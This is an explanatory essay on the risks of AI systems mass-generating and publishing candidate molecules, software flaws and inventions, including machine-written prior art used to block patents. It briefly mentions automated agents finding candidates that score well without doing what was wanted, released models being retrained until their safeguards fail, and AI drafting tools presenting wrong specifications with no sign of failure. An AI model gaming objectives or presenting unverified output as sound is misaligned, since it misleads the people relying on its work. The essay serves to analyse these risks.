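# Risks of AI systems mass-generating and publishing technical possibilities

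## What bulk publication is and how its risks are weighed

AI systems can generate very large numbers of technical possibilities, such as descriptions of inventions, molecules, protein sequences, crystal structures and suspected software flaws. Bulk enumeration means using a machine to generate a set of these possibilities, called candidates, most of which nobody has tested. Bulk publication is the release of all or much of the set to anyone who wants it. A stranger may then find a use for a candidate that its first holder would never have looked at. But nobody can read a million entries before deciding whether to release them.

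Physicists, biologists, locksmiths and programmers have each developed their own practices for handling dangerous knowledge. Most of these practices assume that people make discoveries one at a time and understand what they have found. Both assumptions are less reliable when AI systems generate and publish technical possibilities in bulk.

### From candidate to publication

Bulk publication has four steps. A model generates candidates, a procedure that costs less than a real experiment filters them, a laboratory or test machine checks those that pass, and someone publishes the results. AI has cut the cost of some of these steps far more than others.

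Generating hypotheses has become the cheapest step in research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes the cost of one more hypothesis as approaching zero. Among its examples are programs that can now predict millions of new crystal structures.

AI also makes filtering easier, because an agent can write a simulation and run a first test of its own idea. But simulations are often crude, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that automated agents are good at finding candidates that score well without doing what anyone wanted. They would use simulations to narrow the candidates and experiments to decide which ones work. Narrowing them still takes judgement, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes the new difficulty as choosing which of many plausible candidates deserve further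 analysis.

Testing in the physical world remains slow. *Scaling Science* (2026) notes that experiments use up samples and instrument time, and that reactions and cultures cannot be hurried. In drug development, the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has for decades doubled roughly every nine years, according to figures collected by Tomašev and colleagues, and one estimate puts the cost of bringing a new molecule to market at $2.6 billion. But the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and where a computer can do the checking, testing a possibility may cost little more than generating it.

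That unevenness applies to misuse as well. Someone who hopes to exploit a list of untested molecules must do the same laboratory work as an honest chemist, while someone with a suspected software flaw needs only a computer to test it. The need for laboratory work offers some protection, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on it too heavily. AI systems can now connect several stages of research, from searching the literature to planning experiments and running laboratory equipment, so a person who obtains a candidate may also obtain help with the next steps. The paper calls for proportionate controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedural information.

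Publishing is almost free. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to keep out a good deal of unreliable work. AI has removed this unplanned safeguard. In October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began to require that survey articles pass peer review first, because generative AI had made them so quick to write. A community can keep filtering only while the work of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what its members can do. Ma doubts that better AI alone will fix this, because a better generator lets one person produce many more items at once, while a better checker still has to be applied to each.

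*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the same gap across the whole research process and cites a study in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent merit than human ideas did once people carried them out. All of this evidence concerns papers and research ideas. A database labeled "predicted, untested" misleads fewer people than a fake article does, so the pollution argument against it is weaker, but the burden of checking its entries remains.

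### Lists, results and tools

The word "publishing" covers three acts here, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Someone who wants to use a published list of possibilities must still find out which ones work. Publishing a verified result removes that step, because someone has already done the test. Publishing the tool, meaning the model or program that made the list, lets every user make new lists on whatever they choose, including the things the first team filtered out.

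Who gains from a publication depends on what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that a strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable people who could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to less capable people, who could not have rebuilt it from the paper. A trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run, matter most to people who cannot afford to train one.

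The tool deserves the most caution because its first owner loses control of it completely. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them, and can retrain it until its safeguards stop working. The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall existing copies.

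Teams can also choose a partial release. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, lists research insights, data, models, code and user interfaces as things a team can release separately and to different degrees. A team might describe a finding but withhold the model, or let outsiders query the model through an interface that limits how fast they can use it. The coalition also warns that when an organisation publishes only the parts it judges safe, a student may reconstruct the rest from them.

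A dangerous tool can generate a harmless list of technical possibilities, so a harmless list does not show that the tool is safe. Withholding a list also achieves little once the tool is public, since anyone can run it again.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard", now in general use, in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Convergence Analysis' summary of the paper, *What are information hazards?*, corrects two common misreadings. An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever follows. And hazardous information may still be worth publishing, because the benefits may be larger.

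Bostrom lists about thirty types of information hazard, many of them domestic or trivial, such as spoiling the end of a film. Three matter most for published research. A children's treasure hunt can illustrate all three, and in each case the harm is a ruined game.

- A data hazard lies in specific data. Somebody leaves the organiser's map on a bench, with the prize marked on it.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, without the details. Somebody mentions that the organiser always hides the prize within sight of her kitchen window. A keen child can work out the rest.
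- An attention hazard lies in pointing at something already public. All forty clues have hung on the village noticeboard for a week, and somebody remarks that the ninth is the only one worth reading.

The attention hazard is the least intuitive of the three and probably the most important for machine-made lists. A person who wants to do harm must search through countless options, so anyone who narrows the search helps them, even by repeating known facts. A raw list of a million entries does little to narrow the search, but ranking those entries or publishing a short selection presented as the worrying ones narrows it a lot.

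Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so untested candidates fit it awkwardly. Most entries in a machine-made list may be wrong. For example, a molecule may not do what the model predicted, or a software flaw may not exist. The list is hazardous to the extent that some entries are right, but when it is published, neither the publisher nor the readers know which ones are. The publisher therefore has to estimate the hazard, usually by running another program over the list.

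### What a filter lets through

Suppose a list holds a million candidates, 100 of them hazardous. A very good filter might catch 99% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses one hazardous candidate and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged candidate in a hundred is hazardous, because harmless candidates are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true hits. An expert who spent ten minutes on each flagged candidate would need about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check them all. A team under pressure might loosen the filter instead. If a looser setting flagged only 0.1% of the harmless candidates and caught 90%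 of the hazardous ones, the number flagged would fall to about 1,100, but ten hazardous candidates would get through.

The reject pile is also a risk. About one in 100 of its entries is hazardous, compared with one in 10,000 in the full list. An attacker who obtained the pile would be spared most of the searching, so leaking it would be worse than leaking the same number of entries taken at random.

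How much the one missed candidate matters depends on what it is and whether anybody can find it among 989,902 others. A reader who runs the same filter will not find it, since that filter has already passed it, but a reader with a different filter might. Real publishers are worse off than this example suggests, because they do not know how many hazards there are. They can measure a filter's catch rate only on hazards already recognised, and the candidates of most concern may be unfamiliar ones.

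### Marginal risk

A hazardous entry in a published list may contain nothing new. Marginal risk is the harm that a publication adds beyond what people could already do without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research group GovAI, contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, the total risk, which is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded broad agreement that the risks of releasing AI openly should be judged by marginal risk, relative to closed models and other existing technology.

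Despite agreement on the principle, there are few measurements. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, and found that past studies mostly failed to establish what open models added beyond existing tools such as web search. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

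The result also depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare a new model with unaided people, with the technology of some past year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten releases carries 2% more risk than the one before. Each increase looks negligible, but the tenth release leaves risk about 22% higher than at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let absolute risk climb unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues offer an aviation analogy for the competitor baseline, saying it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more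 passengers.

A fair baseline for judging a list of candidates should include the effort of finding the facts as well as their availability. If the facts are scattered across a thousand papers, gathering and sorting them saves an attacker work, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A baseline that counted only whether the facts were public would understate what the list adds. The baseline should also include the tools people already have. If a capable model is freely available and generated the list in an afternoon, the list adds little, and the more serious decision was the earlier one to release the model.

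### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Marginal risk accounts only for how publication helps people who want to cause harm. Publication also helps people who want to prevent harm, and Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework for comparing the two effects. They wrote after an argument over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their reasoning from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know whether that reasoning applied to AI.

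Assessing the risks of a publication begins with what attackers already know or would learn anyway. The more likely they are to make a discovery independently or get it from other attackers, the less publishing it adds to what they know, and the less keeping it secret can achieve.

The second consideration is whether attackers can use the result. They have to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be almost nothing or may be years of skilled work. Together, the two considerations imply that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The zone extends to people with hardly any skill when ready-made code is published, and to highly skilled people when only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery.

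On the defenders' side, they ask whether defenders learn anything new from the publication and how many more people will work on a solution because of it. Above all, they ask whether a fix exists and how fast it can spread. A fix that requires millions of people to change their behavior spreads more slowly than one a website's owner can make by changing code in one place.

Software does well on nearly all of these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could well have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users little. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it and later tells the public.

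Other fields lack one or more of these conditions. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. He acknowledged that there was no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing details of a virus helps defenders much less if no vaccine can be made in time, and there is still none for HIV. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case because the knowledge helps almost only attackers. A design for a uranium centrifuge, for example, is no help to anyone building a bomb shelter.

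Shevlane and Dafoe placed much AI research closer to the locks than to the software, because AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Partnership on AI adds that a software flaw usually has an owner to notify, while it is unclear whom to warn about a new way to fake video.

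The two authors tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the wider benefits of science and most accidents, so their result is only one input to a decision.

Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the common argument that a publication adds no marginal risk because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, every group publishes, and each can truthfully say that it changed nothing. They would have researchers ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems the better question for bulk enumeration, since many groups with similar models will have similar lists.

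Scale also makes defenders' work harder, which a framework for single discoveries does not show. When a thousand flaws are published together, defenders have to fix all of them, because an attacker needs only one that is still unfixed. Even in software, the case for disclosure depends on repairs keeping pace with discoveries.

### Openness and restraint

Openness lets other people reproduce a published result and find its mistakes, which are common in machine-made candidates. It also lets them reuse the result in other fields, since a candidate that is worthless to a drug company may be just what a materials laboratory needs. Openness can also help defenders learn what they are defending against. Partnership on AI argues that openness can be particularly valuable for high-stakes research, because it lets others work on reducing the harm and lets the public discuss it.

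The remaining argument for publishing is fair access. It is partly about power, because whoever withholds a list still has it. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with spreading decisions about acceptable use among more people and reducing market concentration. Bostrom, though he wrote the standard catalogue of dangerous knowledge, observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. A company, for example, can describe an ordinary trade secret as a safety measure. Publishing can also stop others from claiming an idea, as in defensive publication, where someone publishes an invention so that nobody can patent it.

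The main reason for restraint is that publication cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report* says that downloaded copies of model weights cannot all be recalled, and the same is true of a list of molecules on a public server. Waiting needlessly is therefore easier to correct than publishing wrongly, because a team that waits can still publish later.

This argument is stronger for a short delay than for a long one. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, if a patient dies before a treatment arrives or a flaw stays open because the people who could have repaired it never heard of it. Meanwhile, others may rediscover the result, so keeping it secret becomes less effective over time. A team can also show restraint without withholding a result indefinitely. It can set a release date in advance, wait until another group comes close to the same result, or share sensitive results only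 with vetted people, which is called managed access. Managed access requires someone to do the vetting, and the people turned away will question who gave the vetters that authority.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint has another weakness when several people hold the same information, because any one of them can publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of whether publication would do good. If publication would do harm, most members may see this and keep quiet, but the most optimistic one publishes anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach, but one player decides it would be more fun to tell him.

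If each of N holders has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Take a hypothetical case of 20 holders with a 5% chance each. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. With five holders it would be about 23%, and with fifty about 92%.

The formula assumes that the holders err independently, but real holders read the same papers and talk to one another. If all 20 relied entirely on the same assessment, the chance of a wrongful release would drop back to 5%. Partial overlap usually gives a chance between 5% and 64%. Groups that screen their lists with the same AI model probably share its blind spots, which would make 64% too high for them but would also make them likely to be wrong together.

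The effect resembles the winner's curse in economics. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder therefore bids lower. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment, in which a holder considers what it means that nobody else has acted before acting alone. In their model, where estimates have a typical error of one unit, a lone decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two holders, each should require an estimated benefit of about half a unit, and with four, a full unit.

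Holders can also pool their reasoning or vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February. But when the dispute is about releasing information, explaining the case to every other holder may itself release the information, and a holder often does not know who the others are.

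Bostrom and his co-authors themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that many advances people now value began with someone who ignored the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among those with access to them. A later forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes this objection its central claim. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. They suspect that modern science, which rewards originality and being first, is much less deferential.

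Neither side can prove its case from a few famous examples. But the formula depends on how many people hold the information, and that number rises as AI makes the information easier to generate. People who once had to make a rare discovery before they could share a secret may now need only a copy of the same model and a reason to run it.

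## Machine-written inventions published to block patents

People have been publishing machine-written inventions by the million since 2016. They wanted to stop others from patenting the inventions, which should not be possible once an invention is public. Most of what they published is nonsense, so patents are a fairly harmless area in which to observe bulk publication. The practice still raises the question of whether a possibility counts as known when a machine has printed it but no person has read it, and that question also matters in more dangerous fields.

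### Why a company would give an invention away

A patent allows its owner to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, generally until twenty years after the application. In return, the owner must explain the invention to the public. The patent office grants a patent only if the invention is new and not obvious compared with the prior art, meaning whatever was already public. Almost anything public can count, and Yordy (2021), in *The Library of Babel for Prior Art*, notes that even film scenes and the Bible can be prior art.

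Defensive publication uses this rule to prevent others from patenting an invention. Suppose a bicycle company designs a better folding hinge. A patent would cost it many thousands of dollars, mostly in lawyers' fees, and it doesn't mind if others use the hinge. But if it doesn't publish the design, a rival who later thinks of the same hinge may patent it and demand royalties. So the company's engineers write a description with drawings and enough detail for another engineer to build the hinge, and publish it with a reliable date in a place where engineers and examiners look. No later applicant can then claim that the hinge is new. In the United States, the company can still apply for a patent within a year, because an inventor's own disclosure does not count against the inventor during that time. Elsewhere, publishing may immediately end the company's own chance of a patent.

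The public benefits from this because it gets a working hinge that nobody owns. Villasenor observes in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* that the patent system has always relied on the labour of writing to limit the number of such documents, as science did with papers.

### All Prior Art, Cloem and All the Patents

Alexander Reben, an artist and engineer, launched All Prior Art in 2016. He set out to publish "all possible new prior art", according to the project's description. He hoped to democratise ideas, prompt reform of the patent system and pre-empt patent trolls, which are firms that hold patents to demand money from companies that make things.

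Reben's program draws on the text of US patents and published applications. He told the Daily Dot that it pulls passages at random, removes leftovers such as references to figures, and assembles the rest into paragraphs. It gives each result a timestamp and a unique identifier, then posts it online. *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (Schneider, 2022) reproduces an example. The text starts with a wearable device that has a battery in its detachable strap, shifts abruptly to computer memory and then to treating soil against a harmful organism, and ends with the crimping of a battery case. Its title begins with a computer timestamp for 20 April 2016.

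Counts of the collection differ widely. Quartz's *A clever algorithm generating millions of random ideas is turning the tables*, from the project's early days, gives 4.2 million ideas "and counting". Schneider gives more than 570 million disclosures as of March 2022. Both could be right for their dates. Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art*, a law firm's note, puts the program's speed at about 36,000 ideas a minute, which would produce the smaller total in two hours and the larger in eleven days. The headline of an undated later article, Live in the Future's *107,000 AI-Generated Paragraphs Are Trying to Kill Patent Trolls*, gives a number that fits neither count. It is about a five-thousandth of Schneider's figure, even though the archive was growing, and counting paragraphs instead of disclosures would hardly explain the gap. Reben's own description gives no total.

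The company Cloem sells a more targeted service. Its software takes a customer's patent claim, one of the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers, and rewords and rearranges it into a great many variants. In a 2015 article that Yordy quotes, Ben Hattenbach and Joshua Glucoft described this as brute-force computing that composes thousands of claims covering potentially novel inventions. Cloem has advertised the results as prior art that can stop others from obtaining patents. Because the variants stay close to a real invention, they are more likely to make sense than Reben's random mixtures.

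All the Patents came later and is much more ambitious. Its *About* page recounts how Mike Bommarito, co-founder of the legal data company 273 Ventures, suggested the idea to Damien Riehl, a lawyer and technologist known for All the Music, which computed more than 400 billion melodies and released them into the public domain. Bommarito proposed that they do the same for patents. *How It Works* describes a method that starts by gathering every patent ever filed and splitting each one into its claims. A language model then converts each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings have similar lists, and the program groups those claims together. Finally, the program generates every possible combination of claims.

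Taken literally, that last step could never finish. If there were ten million patents with 15 claims each, to use illustrative figures, there would be 150 million claims and about 11 quadrillion pairs of claims. At the speed of Reben's program, writing out just the pairs, without any combinations of three, would take nearly 600,000 years.

It is also hard to find anything that the project has published. On its home page, All the Patents invites people to "point to our dataset as prior art", but neither that page nor the site's accounts of the method and its origins provide a dataset, a download or a count of the combinations. The site also has a *Resources* page, which lists a podcast, some conference talks and related projects, and according to which a legal data platform originally hosted the application. Unless the combinations are public somewhere else, Riehl and Bommarito have published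 a method for generating prior art but not the prior art itself, and the method alone does not stop anyone from patenting an invention that its output might have described.

### Whether anyone could have found it

Under US law, nobody can patent an invention that was already "described in a printed publication" or "otherwise available to the public". Posting a text online does not automatically make it a printed publication. The leading case is *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), from the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals. Groupon wanted to defeat some patents with a report that a graduate student had put on a University of Maryland web page. The court required Groupon to show that an interested person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the report using reasonable diligence. Groupon could have done so with evidence that a search engine had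 indexed the report or that specialists knew the site as a prominent forum, but it provided neither.

Villasenor argues that giant machine-written databases should fail on both counts. In 1989 the same court held that a library catalogue listing documents only by author and title did not index them meaningfully. A database entry that appears only in response to an unusually exact search phrase seems no easier to find. A forum becomes prominent because people publish good-faith work there, whereas Reben expected most of his output to be nonsense.

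Villasenor also describes how a database's publisher could reply. The *Blue Calypso* court objected that nobody had shown that "any combination of search words" would have turned up the student's report, which suggests that one successful search is enough, however odd its wording. A publisher could also post a list with a working search phrase for every entry. And the skilled person in patent law is a hypothetical figure presumed to know all the relevant prior art, so it may not matter that no real engineer would read the entries.

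Schneider finds nothing in the Patent Act that requires prior art to come from a human, and no reason to treat Reben's entries as unavailable to the public. Villasenor thinks this reading of "available to the public" is too generous, since it would also cover a page that stayed online for an hour.

His argument about searching works better for jumbled prose than for chemistry. A chemist can search a well-built database by drawing a molecule, and can find it among a billion entries about as easily as among a thousand. The case for calling a list of molecules in that form accessible would be much stronger than for anything on Reben's site.

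Whatever the courts decide, these publications can help only if patent examiners look at them. A lawyer told CIO that courts would not mind an algorithm as author, but that without good search, Reben had made "4.2 million more documents that no one is ever going to look at". Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said in NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016) that examiners tend to search narrow domains such as technical journals. Six years after the project's launch, Schneider found no federal court opinion on prior art that cited it.

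### Whether it teaches anything

A reference defeats a patent for lack of novelty only if it describes the invention and enables it, meaning that a skilled reader could use it to make the invention without undue experimentation. The Supreme Court required this in 1870. Courts presume that a published reference is enabling, so even when the reference is gibberish, the inventor must show that it is not enabling.

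Crouch (2024), a law professor who writes the patent blog Patently-O, explains that the presumption first covered inventions claimed in issued patents, which an examiner had at least checked. The Federal Circuit extended it to everything else in a patent in 2003 and to publications of every kind in 2012. In Crouch's example, a conference paper sketches a gearbox but omits the gear ratios and materials. An examiner will presume that an engineer could build the gearbox from the paper unless the applicant proves otherwise.

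The disclosure standard for prior art is also lower than the standard for a patent. An applicant must teach readers to make and use the invention, across the whole range of what the patent claims. A reference only has to teach them to make one version that falls within the claim, without teaching its use, and since a 2005 ruling nobody has had to show that this version works. Courts require more of applicants because they, unlike the author of an old article, are asking for a monopoly, and courts want the teaching to be as broad as the monopoly. But the rule developed when most authors believed in what they were describing.

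### Agilent v. Synthego

The court case closest to this problem involved no AI. Agilent Technologies held two patents on chemically modified guide RNAs. Guide RNAs lead the CRISPR gene-editing system to its target, and the modifications help them resist breaking down. Agilent's competitor Synthego asked the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which can cancel issued patents, to review both patents. Synthego relied mainly on a patent application that another company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, had filed in August 2014, a few months before Agilent's earliest filing, and later abandoned. Pioneer's application proposed many modified guides but gave no test results for the ones relevant to the dispute.

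Agilent called the document a test plan covering more than a quadrillion quadrillion combinations, with no way to choose among them. Its lawyer told the appeal court that the authors "threw everything at the wall", according to Patently-O's *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling* (2025). Synthego had worked backwards from Agilent's claims and found four matching sequences. Agilent Technologies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) adds that two of the four did not work, according to the company's data.

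The board cancelled every claim in May 2023, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision on 11 June 2025. Prost (2025), in *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp*, wrote for the court that disclosures in the prior art are presumptively enabling and need no proof of efficacy. Enablement depended on whether a skilled person could make and use the guides that Agilent had claimed without undue experimentation, not on the enormous number of combinations. The board had found that a skilled person could, because chemists had used the same changes for decades to protect RNA in other systems. Agilent's own results counted against it, since only seven of the roughly 250 guides it tested showed no cutting activity.

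Part of the ruling should reassure inventors who worry about bulk enumeration. Agilent had cited a 2008 case, *Impax*, in which the court found that a patent was not enabling as prior art. That patent named hundreds or thousands of compounds and several diseases, with only broad guidance on dosage. Prost left *Impax* in place but distinguished it because Pioneer had given particular sequences with specific changes at specific positions, in a field where those changes usually worked. A machine-made list of a million molecules under the heading "may treat cancer" looks much more like the patent in *Impax*, while a list of specific variants in a well-understood field looks more like Pioneer's disclosure.

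Agilent then asked the Supreme Court to abolish the presumption for publications and to overturn or narrow the rule on efficacy. In its petition, Agilent warned of an AI system that lists every compound chemists can currently make and researchers have ever contemplated, and labels them all cures for cancer. A company that later proved one of them to be a cure could lose its patent because of an untested entry. Crouch (2025) shared this concern in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*, writing that nobody can sort good entries from bad in advance, but a challenger can identify the good ones in hindsight.

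Synthego replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Agilent had not raised these objections in the lower court, that the board had relied on evidence and mentioned the presumption only in passing, and that the concerns about AI were speculative. On 30 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Fed Circuit Blog, *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp*). The refusal leaves the presumption in force but does not endorse the ruling.

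Agilent's cancer example probably overstates the danger, given *Impax*. But an inventor who faces such a list must still pay experts to show that it is not enabling prior art, and that argument has rarely succeeded in recent years, according to White & Case's *Federal Circuit reinforces standard for prior art enablement in CRISPR dispute*.

### Whether it makes an invention obvious

An invention that no single document describes is still unpatentable if a skilled person would have found it obvious to combine what several documents describe. Riehl and Bommarito hope to make it harder for inventions to count as non-obvious by publishing every trivial recombination. Most inventions do combine things that people already knew, as the Supreme Court observed in 2007.

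Showing that an invention is obvious takes more than a list of its parts, however. The board found some of Agilent's narrower claims obvious by combining Pioneer's guides with two scientific articles about particular chemical changes. It had to explain why a chemist would have wanted to combine them and would have expected the result to work. It gave weight to several research groups having independently proposed the same kinds of change. A program that prints every pairing provides no such evidence, because it would have printed the pairing whether or not it made sense, so one chemist's passing suggestion is better evidence of obviousness.

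Crouch notes that AI is good at finding connections between distant fields, which could also affect obviousness by widening the range of documents that a skilled person might be expected to combine. Villasenor thinks courts should not respond by demanding more of every inventor, partly because the law already presumes that the skilled person knows all the prior art, and partly because only a few people have the best tools at first. The second reason weakens as more people get those tools.

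### Whether a person must have understood it

Villasenor also makes a more basic argument that does not depend on search engines. The skilled person is supposed to know what people in the field know, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect that person to know "art" that, as far as anyone can show, no human has ever understood. He would therefore not count such databases as printed publications.

Yordy also thinks that society probably gains nothing from the publication of a text if neither a person nor the machine recognises that it describes a new invention. He would still let machine-written text count as prior art if it met a requirement of conception, which Crouch describes as ensuring that the disclosure has added to public knowledge and undergone some evaluation. He would also end the presumption of enablement. Hattenbach and Glucoft, whose position Crouch summarises, focus on quality.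 They argue that inventors should not have to account for millions of variants of which only a few make sense, but that a focused set of good ones might fairly count as prior art. They too warn against automatically presuming that machine-written disclosures are enabling. Crouch does not mind a machine author as long as the work advances the art.

A test of human understanding would be hard to apply because a text does not show who has read it. A publisher could pay people to skim each entry and sign a form, while a clear, correct description that any chemist would understand might fail because its publisher never opened the file. A focus on quality avoids this problem, but courts would have to decide how much nonsense to tolerate. Dropping the presumption seems the simplest fix. Every text would remain available, and whoever relied on one would have to show that it taught something. Nobody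 would have to prove whether a machine wrote it. IBM recommended this to the US patent office for both human and machine texts, as Agilent Technologies pointed out in its petition.

IBM was responding to a consultation the office opened on 30 April 2024. The office asked fifteen questions, including whether AI-generated disclosures qualify as prior art, whether the answer should depend on human involvement, and whether the presumption of enablement is appropriate for such disclosures. Novartis replied that large, automatically generated lists of theoretical compounds, genetic sequences or antibodies should not defeat patents if the disclosures are speculative or do not work. The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried that applicants would have to disprove large numbers of references one by one.

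The consultation seems to have produced no rule by early 2026. In February of that year, Synthego told the Supreme Court that the consultation might still resolve the AI questions, and that the patent office had asked whether Congress should amend the law. It is unclear whether the office acted later in 2026. The office has issued guidance requiring people to review AI-drafted submissions, but that guidance governs what applicants file and does not change the status of machine-written prior art.

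### The Stanford test of AI-written specifications

Reben's program could only shuffle sentences, but language models write descriptions that look right. In *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures* (*Nature Biotechnology*), a Stanford team tested how far such descriptions could be trusted. The team, made up of law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, former patent examiner Victoria Fang and engineering professor Nicholas Ouellette, had three AI tools write patent specifications, the part of a patent that explains how to make and use the invention. Two of the tools, Edge and Vaero, were built for patent drafting, and the third was ChatGPT-4o. The specifications covered four technologies from fluid dynamics. Two already existed and probably appeared in the tools' training data, while the other two were hypothetical, and nobody had worked out how to make them.

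Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that, for the existing technologies, the tools generally gave enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the invention, though with some errors. For the hypothetical ones, no tool found a workable solution. All of them produced credible specifications that were wrong or speculative, with no indication that they had failed. Fang judged that texts of both kinds would often satisfy examiners at their current level of scrutiny.

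Four technologies from one field are a small sample, and ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. Newer models would probably solve more of the hypothetical problems, but their wrong answers would probably also read more smoothly, so the finding about appearances is more likely to hold. The team expects examiners to grant patents to people who have not worked out how to make their inventions, and to refuse patents because of earlier AI-written documents that never disclosed the invention. The presumption of enablement makes the second mistake more likely because it treats a convincing fake the same as a real description.

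The researchers propose requiring inventors to build at least one version before filing or meet stricter disclosure standards. They would also train examiners better, bring in outside experts, use AI to flag doubtful texts, and allow challenges to a patent's disclosure after the current nine-month limit. Most of these reforms concern patents and applications. A requirement to build the invention first would not apply to people who publish defensively, because they don't file applications.

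### Who gains and who pays

Publishing machine-written inventions is supposed to lead to fewer patents on trivial ideas, and so fewer threats against people who make things. A patent on an obvious combination can cost a small company a lot of money even if a court would eventually cancel it, and a public text that anyone can cite might be a cheap defence. But there is little sign that machine-written texts have prevented such patents so far. Challengers can already attack patents on trivial combinations as obvious, so a machine-written text adds least against the very patents it is meant to prevent.

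The harm falls more heavily on worthwhile inventions. Paying a lawyer to search hundreds of millions of paragraphs makes sense only when the patent is valuable, such as one protecting a successful drug, and by then its owner has spent years showing which candidate works. Yordy argues that inventors who expect to lose at that point may keep their discoveries as trade secrets or not pursue them. Agilent and Novartis have an interest in making the same argument, but it holds wherever testing is expensive and copying is cheap. The problem matters less in software or simple mechanics, where testing an idea costs little.

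The volume also burdens examiners. An examiner who spent one second on each of the 570 million entries that Schneider reported would need 18 years without a break. In practice examiners will ignore them, so any good ideas among them will go unnoticed. Engineers can learn about a hinge they can use from an ordinary defensive publication, but an entry in an archive too large to read may inform nobody until somebody cites it against a patent.

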